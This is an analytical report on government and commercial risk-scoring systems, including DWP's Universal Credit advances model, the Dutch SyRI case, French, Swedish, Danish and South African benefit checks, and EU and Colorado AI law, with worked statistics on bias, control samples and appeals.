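The random low-risk requests that DWP mixes with flagged ones also serve as a control sample. Because staff aren't told which requests are which, they can't make the model look better than it is by searching harder through the flagged ones. Reviewing the sample also catches some of the fraud that the model misses. This is a good design, and better than what most agencies in this field seem to do.

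On this evidence, DWP calculates that the model is 2.9 times more effective than random selection. It divides the rate of confirmed fraud among high-risk requests by the rate in a combined sample of high-risk and low-risk requests, drawn "in equal proportions". The figure of 2.9 makes sense only if this means that DWP gives each kind of request its true share of the total, for instance by sampling 1 in 50 of both. If half the sample were high-risk, its fraud rate would be at least half the high-risk rate, and the ratio could not exceed 2.

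If so, the share of detectable fraud that the model finds is easy to calculate:

share of fraud found = share of requests referred × 2.9

If the model refers 2% of requests, it finds about 6% of the fraud that staff would find by reviewing every request. That is three times what random selection would find, but the model still misses nearly all the fraud because it flags so few people. The age results show that the referral rate for people under 66 can be at most 5.7% (2.80 ÷ 49.24), so the model can hardly find more than about 17% of the fraud.

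DWP doesn't give the size of its control sample or a margin of error for the 2.9 figure. Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the department has no formal random enquiry programme to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). It infers the level from wider statistics, which put fraud and error on advances between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25.

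The control sample may be too small for that purpose. If 0.5% of requests are fraudulent, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about five fraudulent requests on average, but the count could easily be two or nine by chance. To measure the rate to within a fifth of its true value, DWP would need to find around 100 fraudulent requests, which means reviewing about 20,000 requests at random. Most of those reviews would delay an honest person's money, so a smaller sample, with results combined over several years, may be fairer. DWP should then publish the uncertainty along with the ratio.

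### DWP's conclusion and its critics

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination, unfair treatment or harm to legitimate claimants, and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. Its reasons were that a person makes every decision, that the typical delay is a day, and that the model is much better than random selection. It also promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality.

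Waiting an extra day for an advance is far less harmful than losing benefits for months, as some people did in Rotterdam. But DWP's median delay covers only people whose requests staff approved, so it leaves out anyone whom staff wrongly refused. It also doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, which matters because people ask for an advance when they can't pay their bills.

The benefits are small too. Schofield told the committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. That is roughly 2,300 requests a year, each saving no more than about £700. DWP can't say what the model costs, because it doesn't separate that from its other spending on data analytics.

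These figures also suggest that the invented rates above are too favourable to the model. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. If the model scored that many requests and referred 2% of them, 2,300 correct referrals would give a hit rate of only 8%, and nearly 26,000 people a year would have had to supply evidence needlessly. If it referred 0.5%, the hit rate would be 33% and about 4,700 people would have been wrongly referred. DWP must already know the actual referral rate, and "minimal" is hard to assess without it.

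In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, says the low savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. DWP's best reply is that without a model it might have to demand evidence from everyone, which would burden far more honest people. But DWP has other fraud checks, so the useful comparison would be between its controls with and without the model. Schofield credits the whole set of controls, not the model alone, with preventing a much larger amount of fraud.

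The missing data are a more serious weakness. British equality law protects nine characteristics, but DWP could test only age. Claimants do not have to answer its equality questions, and DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of the people referred have answered. It therefore has no results for race, sex or disability, or for combinations such as older women.

DWP has a reason for the 70% rule, since missing answers can make the results very uncertain. Suppose the model refers 1,000 people and 600 state their ethnicity, of whom 120 are Black. Black people could make up anything from 12% to 52% of all those referred, depending on the 400 who didn't answer. DWP could narrow that range by contacting a random sample of a few hundred of the 400 and explaining that their answers won't affect their claims. A modest survey like this would make a test possible, so Amnesty International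 went too far when it told MPs that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". But DWP can't reasonably cite the lack of results as reassurance.

The published results partly support the Public Law Project's earlier argument that a system for detecting fraud in advances discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. The figures for 2024–25 fit this argument for age and nationality. However, the model referred people who reported an illness only about a third as often as others, which suggests the opposite for disability. Reported illness isn't the same as disability in law, so the figures don't settle whether the model discriminated against disabled people.

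DWP was slow to release any of this. In December 2024 the minister Andrew Western refused to publish the assessment of the model's effect on equality, arguing that doing so would undermine fraud prevention (Western, 2024, *Department for Work and Pensions*). DWP had already told the public that an analysis in early 2024 raised no "immediate concerns" of discrimination. Outsiders could not check such claims until July 2025, when the first published ratios showed large differences.

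### Developments in 2026

The Department for Work and Pensions (2026) sent the Public Accounts Committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness in a letter dated 10 July, which the committee published in September. To answer the critics, such an assessment needs to include the number of people referred, the hit rate, the cost, and a new comparison of groups after the model is retrained.

In August the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who stayed in Britain after Brexit, closed its own inquiry without further action. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that DWP showed IMA staff classified data and assured them that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. The IMA concluded that EU citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage.

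That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a relative likelihood of 2.27. Other features can still act as proxies for nationality after it is removed from a model, as the French benefits score showed. DWP's figures group EU citizens with other non-UK nationals. EU citizens may do better than the rest of that group, but the evidence that could show this is secret.

Members of Parliament have also struggled to get figures. In October the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims machine-learning models had referred for investigation, and what the referral and outcome rates were by protected characteristic. In the published exchange, *Social Security Benefits* (Spencer and Greenwood, 2026), Lilian Greenwood replied that DWP doesn't use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. The reply may be accurate, because the advances model refers requests to caseworkers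 for review, but a claimant waiting for money would hardly notice the difference.

The same month, the National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* found that DWP had many elements of an effective approach, including small trials before wider use, but that it should apply good practice more consistently and share what it learns. This conclusion covers innovation across the department and does not assess the advances model.

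In November DWP was testing another model on live claims, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). It helps select existing claims for Targeted Case Review, a programme that looks for incorrect payments. DWP says staff will make all the decisions.

A wrong flag can do more harm here than in the advances model. According to the National Audit Office, a claimant under review has two weeks to send evidence and may have payments suspended after missing the deadline. In December, Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) reported that DWP had repeatedly reviewed a woman's claim despite knowing of her history of suicidal thoughts. Her complaint is about the reviews themselves, for which DWP had been selecting claims by simple rules or at random. If a model starts choosing the cases, DWP should count how often it picks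 the same person again after a review that found nothing wrong.

The programme also shows how a control sample can mislead. In 2024–25 its targeted reviews found errors in 20% of claims, while reviews of a separate random sample found them in 24%. This doesn't establish that targeting did worse than chance, because the random sample counted errors as small as 10 pence and the targeted reviews were looking for larger ones. For a fair comparison, DWP needs to review both sets of claims in the same way and count the same errors.

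### Hospital checks and the EU's rules

Many hospitals don't know how well their models work on their own patients. Using a 2023 survey, Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked for bias.

Hospitals with high operating margins, and those in larger health systems, were more likely to check their models for accuracy and bias. Patients at poorer, independent hospitals are therefore less likely to have anyone looking for errors in their scores. Most hospitals with models got them from the company that supplies their electronic records, and outside tests of Epic's models show how far a supplier's accuracy figures can differ from local results. The survey may also overstate how much checking takes place, because hospitals reported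 on themselves and could count a single test before launch as a check. Even a hospital that checks for both accuracy and bias may not know whether its doctors use an overdose score to turn patients away.

The EU's AI Act divides the monitoring of a high-risk system between its developer and the organization that uses it, called the deployer. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system's operation and to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the regulator. Deployers must also report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months.

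Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan, and to use the data to check that the system still meets the act's requirements. Deployers may supply some of the data. This monitoring could help detect faults that a single hospital or welfare office has too few cases to find.

Both articles are better suited to finding a faulty system than a dishonest user. A deployer that uses a score for a forbidden purpose also holds the logs that might prove it, and the act doesn't require a welfare score's logs to record who opened each score. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, given that parents in the Dutch childcare scandal spent years trying to establish why officials had singled them out. Agencies have had little time to work under either article, so there is no good evidence yet on whether the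 duties prevent harm.

### A monitoring plan

Monitoring the county's overdose score would start with the log of who opened each patient's score. The log should also record every export, with the recipient and the reason. Someone outside the clinics should read the log each month and look for users who had no reason to open the scores, such as a billing clerk who has opened 200 of them. Logs should be kept for at least as long as patients have to file a complaint.

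Nobody can tell from a log why a doctor cut a dose, but comparing patients just above and just below the threshold can help show whether the flag leads to cuts. The two groups are almost the same, except that the software flags the patients above the threshold. Suppose doctors cut the doses of 40 of the 500 patients just below it and 75 of the 500 just above. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large, so the flag probably led to about 35 of the cuts. Some of these may be legitimate, because a nurse's check can uncover a dangerous combination of drugs. The second doctor who reviews dose cuts can separate the legitimate cuts from the forbidden ones.

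The county also needs a control sample of unflagged patients. It can follow their hospital records without contacting them, so the patients lose only some privacy. A fraud department has to use controls more sparingly, because it must put each person in the sample through a review. Both should keep staff from knowing which cases are controls, and publish the number of cases as well as the ratio.

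For each group, the monitoring report should give the number of people flagged, the hit rate and the share wrongly flagged. Ratios between groups are not enough, because wrongly flagging 0.2% of one group and 0.1% of another gives the same ratio as wrongly flagging 40% and 20%, but the second gap affects far more people. The report should also compare what happened after the flag, because groups with equal error rates can still differ in how often a flag leads to help or to a refusal.

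Stopping rules set out in advance which results will suspend the score. DWP had a band of acceptable ratios and found results far outside it, but it used the band only to decide where to look further and kept the model running. Amsterdam ended its pilot after poor results. A rule for a fraud score could stop referrals if any large group's share of wrong referrals is more than 1.25 times another's in two consecutive quarters.

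Requiring two results in a row avoids needless shutdowns. If an agency tests one measure every month and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Misuse needs a faster response, and a single confirmed case of a score reaching an insurer or the police without legal authority should be enough to cut off that recipient the same day. The rules should also depend on what the score is used for. Suspending a fraud score spares people an investigation, but if nurses use a score to decide which patients to visit, suspending it takes help away from those patients. The county should first try to replace that score with a simpler way of choosing whom to visit.

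One named person should be responsible for all of this and have the power to switch the score off. In the county's statement, that person is the medical director, who should not also have a savings target that the score helps to meet. The person responsible needs a tested fallback, such as a short points system or the previous referral process, because managers will be reluctant to stop using a faulty score if they have nothing to replace it with.

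## Appeals, regulators and courts

The county's medical director might keep the overdose score running after its results have triggered the stopping rules. Patients would then have to appeal, complain to a regulator or sue. Like most people who are scored, they would start at a disadvantage, because the organization using the score holds the score, the data and often the money in dispute.

### What a person needs in order to object

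People first need to be told that a score affected the decision about them, while they still have time to appeal. A line on a website saying that an agency "may use automated tools" isn't enough, because it doesn't tell them whether the model flagged them.

The notice should give reasons specific enough for the applicant to spot a mistake. An applicant who reads "We counted a deposit of 700 rand on 3 May as income, and the limit is 624" knows what to dispute, while one who reads only "You did not meet our criteria" has nothing to check. If the model is complicated, the agency can change one feature at a time, as the reporters did with Rotterdam's data, and list the changes that would have brought the score below the threshold.

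EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind them. Organizations often argue that the restriction doesn't apply because a member of staff made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score when they accept or refuse someone. A claimant may still struggle to prove how much weight staff gave the score.

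Next, the person needs a way to correct the data. The agency has to fix the record at its source and then recalculate the score, or the mistake will come back with the next monthly import. The appeal must also let people submit evidence that the model never used, because the conclusion can be wrong even when the data are right. For example, a Kenyan farmer whose harvest failed may still own the phone that raises the family's predicted income.

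When someone appeals, the agency should usually hold off on any harmful action until the appeal is decided, because it can absorb a temporary loss more easily than someone whose rent is due. Suppose an agency flags 100 people who each receive €1,000 a month, reviews take three months, and 70 of the 100 have done nothing wrong. If the agency stops paying during the reviews, those 70 people go without €210,000 between them. If it keeps paying, it gives €90,000 to the other 30 and can try to recover that money later.

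Finally, people need compensation, because back payment doesn't restore a flat lost in the meantime. Compensation also gives the organization a financial reason to prevent mistakes.

### South Africa's relief grant

Rejected applicants for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant can appeal, but the appeal is nearly useless. The grant began in May 2020 and pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to people with little or no income. Its vetting system applies fixed rules rather than calculating a risk score, but rejected applicants face the same difficulties as people challenging a score.

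Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, describes how software vets applicants by checking their bank accounts and searching government databases for signs of other income or support. Regulations from April 2022 made applications online-only and in many cases treated the software's result as final. The software could count any deposit as income, even a loan or money held for someone else. The government had meant to reach about 18.3 million people, but the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Changes in the income rules, rather than mistakes, may explain some of the fall.

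Suppose a woman's sister lends her 700 rand. The bank check finds the deposit, which is above the monthly limit of 624 rand, and the software rejects her. When she appeals online, the software checks the same account and finds the same deposit. A letter from her sister would show that the money was a loan, but Fasken's *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports that the regulations restricted unsuccessful applicants' use of new evidence.

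The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations in July 2023. They put the database checks' wrongful exclusion rate at 33% and the appeal rejection rate at 99%, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). If a third of the people who appealed had been wrongly excluded, about 33 of every 100 appeals should have succeeded, but on the claimants' figures only one did.

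In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those on online-only applications, the bank and database checks, and new evidence. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, increase the grant progressively, and raise the income limit in line with the cost of living. In March, Judge Leonard Twala gave the government permission to appeal because of the case's "complexity and seriousness" (Damons 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*).

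The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The government argued that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to 139 billion rand a year, and the judges asked whether online applications unfairly exclude people without phones, internet access or digital skills (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The cost is a serious objection to a larger grant for more people, but a weak one to letting a rejected applicant submit a letter, since that mainly helps people who already qualify.

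*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled by 25 November. About 8 million people now receive the grant, and the government has put off a permanent replacement until the judgment. In August, 19 months after the claimants won, the income limit was still 624 rand.

### What benefit recipients think of an appeal

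Agencies sometimes offer a right of appeal to reassure people about automation. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and Britain that tested how well this works. Participants chose between a human decision after a longer wait, such as eight weeks, and a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of a wrongful refusal.

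Many people accepted a small loss of accuracy for a shorter wait, but benefit recipients were significantly more reluctant than others. People who didn't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust the AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. An agency that relies on a general opinion poll could therefore misjudge the views of the people its system affects.

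In the British survey, researchers told some participants that they could appeal to a human administrator. This raised trust slightly but did little to change their overall view of the AI. The appeal was hypothetical, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to one they had seen work. Their caution still seems reasonable, because a claimant who wins an appeal after three months may have been unable to pay rent in the meantime. Agencies shouldn't treat the existence of an appeal as evidence that claimants accept a score.

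### The SyRI judgment

Appeals deal with one decision at a time, but a court can stop a whole system. The best-known system stopped this way is SyRI (System Risk Indication), which Dutch authorities used to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law.

Braun's *High-Risk Citizens* described SyRI before the trial. A group of agencies, usually led by a municipality, asked to use it in a particular area. The law allowed them to combine 17 categories of personal data, including employment, taxes, fines, debts, benefits, health-insurance status and return to work after illness. A government data service merged the files and replaced names with codes before the software applied its risk model. The service then decoded only the flagged records and sent them to the social affairs ministry. An analyst there removed obvious mistakes, such as pensioners flagged for apparently hiding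 a shared household because they lived in the same retirement home. The ministry passed the remaining "risk reports" to the agencies, which could send inspectors.

The agencies used SyRI in parts of Capelle aan den IJssel, Eindhoven, Haarlem and Rotterdam. Officials in Capelle justified their request by citing council housing, debt, truancy and "multi-problem families". The ministry had results only for Capelle, where 62 of 113 risk reports led to no finding of a violation. It put the money recovered or saved at €496,000. Residents didn't know that the software had flagged them, and the ministry refused to publish the indicators because lawbreakers might use them to avoid detection.

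Several civil-rights groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled for them under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 protects private life, but a state may interfere with it if doing so has a proper legal basis, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate.

In the SyRI case, the court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But it held that a state using new technology this way has a special responsibility to balance the benefits against the intrusion. Linking so much data was a serious intrusion, and a risk report could significantly affect someone's private life even though it was not a penalty. Neither the court nor the residents could check how the model worked, the law didn't require the authorities to tell people about a report, and there was too little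 independent review. Because the agencies used SyRI in poor neighbourhoods, the model might have linked poverty or migrant background to fraud, and nobody outside the government could rule that out.

The court held that the legislation behind SyRI had no binding force. *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Frota, 2026) attributes the ruling to the system's opacity and its concentration on poor areas. The government didn't appeal.

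The court did not forbid agencies to link data or score people for fraud, and it did not find that SyRI had actually discriminated. A government could try again with less data, published indicators, notice to residents and independent checks. The claimants benefited greatly from not having to prove bias in a model they had never seen, because the court counted the state's secrecy against the state. An agency that publishes its model can largely avoid the argument about secrecy, so challengers have to address whether the model's effects are justified.

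### The French case

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, faces that question in a case against the family benefits agency, CNAF. Fifteen organizations brought the case in October 2024 under data protection law and the ban on discrimination. Ten more joined in January 2026, and the 25 include trade unions, a single mothers' group and European digital-rights organizations.

The Défenseur des droits, France's official ombudsperson, gave the court an opinion in October 2025. La Quadrature du Net says the opinion confirmed serious discrimination in the score. The coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. A referral could settle the question for every member state but would probably add a year or more to the case.

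The written stage was due to close at the end of January 2026, and the coalition expected a hearing that spring. Amnesty International, whose French section is one of the claimants, describes the case in *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) but does not mention a ruling.

CNAF changed its model during the case, which complicates the court's task. The plaintiffs first challenged the old model, then had to show that the new one also selects disadvantaged groups too often. An agency can replace a formula much faster than judges can rule on it. A judgment on when irregular income or family circumstances may count against a benefit claimant would therefore stay relevant longer than one about a particular set of odds ratios.

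### Sweden and Denmark

A regulator can sometimes act faster than a court because it can inspect an agency's records without waiting for a trial. In 2018, Sweden's social insurance inspectorate criticized unequal treatment by a machine-learning system that the Social Insurance Agency had used since at least 2013 to select benefit applicants for fraud investigations. The agency rejected the criticism and kept using the system.

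In November 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published an investigation, with support from Amnesty International. They found that the system disproportionately flagged women, people on low incomes, people without degrees, and people who were born abroad or had foreign-born parents. The data protection authority then opened an inquiry, and the agency shut the system down after more than a decade of scoring. In its June 2026 report, Amnesty credits these events for the shutdown but doesn't say when it happened. The system was no longer in use by then, so the agency stopped using it within about 19 months of the investigation's publication.

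Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, has prevented outsiders from getting that far. It uses up to 60 models to look for fraud, and Amnesty's researchers got partial access to four of them (Amnesty International UK). One, called "Really Single", estimates whether someone claiming benefits as a single person has a partner. Its inputs include "atypical" living arrangements, which could cover several generations sharing a home, as many migrant families do. Another, "Model Abroad", scores people's ties to countries outside the European Economic Area to find those who may have left Denmark while still claiming.

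Amnesty reported that 90% of the cases opened because of Model Abroad involved no fraud, according to Fortune (2024). That is a high false discovery rate, but judging the model also requires knowing how often random checks would find fraud. The model would be ten times as effective as chance if 1% of randomly chosen claimants had moved away without reporting it, but no better than chance if 10% had.

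Outsiders can't find out much more. In GIJN's *How We Did It*, Amnesty's investigators write that the agency refused a joint audit of its code and data. The agency also said it held no demographic data on the people it scored and overwrote records of who had been high-risk. Without demographic data, it can't test its models for discrimination, and because records are overwritten, a person wrongly flagged last year may have no score left to challenge. Amnesty interviewed 34 people, including officials and benefit recipients, and some recipients described constant fear of an investigation. These interviews show how much harm a check can do, but they don't establish how often the models cause that harm.

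### The EU's bans and its high-risk list

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned a few uses of AI, including systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation. This ban applies if the system materially distorts their behaviour, or is meant to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A model that finds people in debt and pushes them towards a ruinous loan might qualify. A welfare-fraud score probably wouldn't, because it is meant to select claimants for checks, not to influence their behaviour.

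The other relevant ban is on social scoring. It covers systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the rating leads to either of two results:

- worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from;
- treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply this ban to welfare. An agency may not estimate the risk of fraud from irrelevant facts such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media, but it may use relevant, lawfully collected benefit data. Under these guidelines, Rotterdam's use of whether claimants played sports would be hard to defend, while CNAF's use of income and benefit data would be much easier to defend. Amnesty argues that the Danish system probably falls under the ban. Computer Weekly reports that the Danish agency disagreed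 but didn't explain why.

Most of the scores that governments and companies use on vulnerable people are legal under the act but may count as high-risk. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. It also includes credit scoring, except to detect financial fraud, and life and health insurance. It doesn't include car insurance or most marketing. An agency could argue that a fraud score doesn't assess eligibility because staff only use it to choose whose eligibility to check. Fixed rules such as South Africa's are generally outside the act, regardless of how well they work.

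In 2026 the EU agreed to delay the duties for systems on this list until 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the high-risk systems they already use comply. Until then, claimants have to rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law, as they do in the French case.

### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024. It covered important decisions in areas such as housing, credit, insurance and healthcare. The law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to carry out impact assessments. The legislature postponed its start date from February to June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect.

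The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the general duty of care and the compulsory impact assessments, but keeps several rights for individuals. Deployers will have to tell people that they use automated technology in an important decision and explain an unfavourable result. People will also be able to correct wrong data and ask for human review.

These rights give people much of what they need to object, but only if they notice a problem. Someone refused a flat can correct an old debt on their credit file, but can't tell from one refusal that a scoring system rejects voucher holders as a group. The original law would have required companies to look for that kind of fault. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law, so a person whom a company ignores must rely on the state to act.

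### Whether to ban risk profiling

Amnesty International no longer thinks better rules are enough. In *Automating Suspicion*, it calls on governments to ban systems in policing, migration and social security that estimate whether a person will break a law or rule. The ban would cover systems based on fixed rules as well as machine learning, even if a person makes the final decision. In *Global* (2026), the statement that accompanied the report, Amnesty also asks authorities to stop developing, producing and selling such systems.

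Amnesty argues that fraud scores rely on proxies that reflect poverty and discrimination, so they select disadvantaged groups more often even after agencies delete sensitive features. Human-rights courts require very weighty reasons for unequal treatment on grounds such as race, and administrative convenience or savings are not normally enough. Amnesty also argues that staff review comes too late, because the unequal treatment begins when the system selects someone.

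Amnesty's researchers reviewed 133 scientific publications and consulted academics who are more favourable to prediction. Their legal argument is stronger than some of their statistics. They wrongly claim that when fraud is rare, almost any targeted method is guaranteed to find more of it than random selection. A profile based on something irrelevant, such as the last digit of a phone number, would do no better than chance.

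Dutch students who live away from their parents get larger grants. The education agency, DUO, decided whose address to check using a profile based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Between 28% and 39% of the students it selected had claimed wrongly, compared with 3.6% to 3.8% in random samples. The government later accepted that the profile was discriminatory. Amnesty International argues that a method that is wrong more than 60% of the time can't be called effective, although random checks found no wrongful claim about 96% of the time.

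Suppose, as an invented example with similar rates, that 100,000 students receive the grant and 3,700 of them have claimed it wrongly. The profile fits 5,000 students, 33% of whom have claimed wrongly. The agency can check some of the students who fit the profile, or a random sample of all 100,000.

| Method | Wrong claims found | Honest students checked who fit the profile | Other honest students checked |
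|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, 1,000 checks | 330 | 670 (20%) | 0 |
| Random, 1,000 checks | 37 | 33 (1%) | 930 (1%) |
| Random, 8,900 checks | 329 | 298 (8.9%) | 8,273 (8.9%) |
| Everyone, 100,000 checks | 3,700 | 3,350 (100%) | 92,950 (100%) |

With 1,000 checks, random selection is far better for honest students who fit the profile, but the agency finds only about a ninth as many wrong claims as it does with profiling. To find as many as profiling does, it would have to check more than 8,500 honest students instead of 670. Even then, honest students who fit the profile would be checked less than half as often as under profiling. Supporters of targeting care most about how many needless checks there are, while Amnesty is most concerned with who faces them.

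The type of check therefore matters. Asking 8,900 students for a rental contract may be justified for the sake of equal treatment. Inspecting 8,900 homes is much harder to justify, but so is sending inspectors mainly to students from migrant families. An outside audit of DUO's profile found statistical support only for distance from the parents' home, which correlated strongly with migrant background.

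Checking everyone automatically is no safer than selecting people by risk score if the checks are done badly. The South African system checks every applicant and, like Australia's Robodebt scheme, did not use machine learning. Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with other records and wrongly accused about 400,000 people of misreporting their income, according to Amnesty. A mismatch between two records is a better reason to contact someone than a resemblance to past offenders, but only if staff ask about the mismatch before they stop payments or demand money.

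Dutch official bodies disagree about whether to replace data-driven profiling. In May 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism found little convincing evidence that it is effective, and called on the authorities to replace it with fair alternatives such as random selection. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had taken a less absolute position in 2025, when it published a framework for testing whether a profile finds more violations than random checks do.

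Amnesty's case is most persuasive where a flag leads to a home visit or suspended payments and the model barely beats chance, as in Rotterdam. DUO's profile performed much better, so the objection to it has to be about equality, not accuracy. A default ban with narrow exceptions would reflect both points. An agency could use a profile if it had shown that the profile works much better than random selection on its own claimants, tested who is wrongly flagged, and limited the first check to a question that people can answer by post.

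### Who exposed the systems, and how long it took

The table gives the time from a system's first known use to the event that stopped or changed it, unless it lists another starting point. Amsterdam stopped quickly because it had decided to measure its pilot's results. The states in the Medicaid case could sue within weeks because they had lawyers and knew the sharing had begun. Most other systems ran for years before outsiders had enough evidence to challenge them. The table includes only exposed systems, so it may understate how long a harmful score usually stays in use.

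| System | Who exposed the problem | What stopped or changed it | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | The city's own tests | The city ended the live pilot | About 5 months |
| Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score | The city's audit office and internal reviews, later reporters | The city suspended it | 4 years |
| SyRI | Civil-rights groups | A court struck down its legal basis | Over 5 years after parliament approved the rules |
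| Dutch childcare benefit checks | Parents, the press and the data protection authority | The highest court for such cases ended automatic full repayment, and the government later resigned | 14 years after the first wrong accusations |
| CNAF's overpayment score | La Quadrature du Net and other groups | CNAF replaced the model and published its code; the lawsuit continues | About 15 years |
| Sweden's benefit-fraud score | An inspectorate, then reporters | The agency shut it down after a regulator opened an inquiry | At least 11 years |
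| Denmark's benefit-fraud models | Amnesty International | No known shutdown | – |
| Universal Credit advances model | Campaigners, then DWP's own figures | DWP promised to retrain it but kept using it | About 3 years |
| South Africa's grant vetting | The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants | The High Court struck down the rules; the government's appeal is undecided | Nearly 3 years after the 2022 rules |
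| Kenya's health-contribution model | A consultancy before launch, then reporters | The government promised changes but still uses a means test | Over 2 years so far |
| US care-management score | Obermeyer and colleagues | The developer tested a better label; later use is unclear | At least 6 years |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Researchers and disability advocates | The county dropped benefit records from the model, but other objections remain | About 2 years |
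| NarxCare | Doctors, legal scholars and an advocacy group | The FDA rejected one petition; no known shutdown | – |
| nH Predict | Patients' families and reporters | The lawsuit continues | 3 years since it began |
| Medicaid data sharing | State governments | A court restricted it, and the agencies then broke the limits | 2 months |
| Epsilon's lists | Federal prosecutors | A criminal charge and a settlement | 13 years after the sales began, and 4 after they ended |
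| SafeRent's tenant score | Rejected applicants | A settlement restricted its use for voucher holders | About 2½ years after the lawsuit began |
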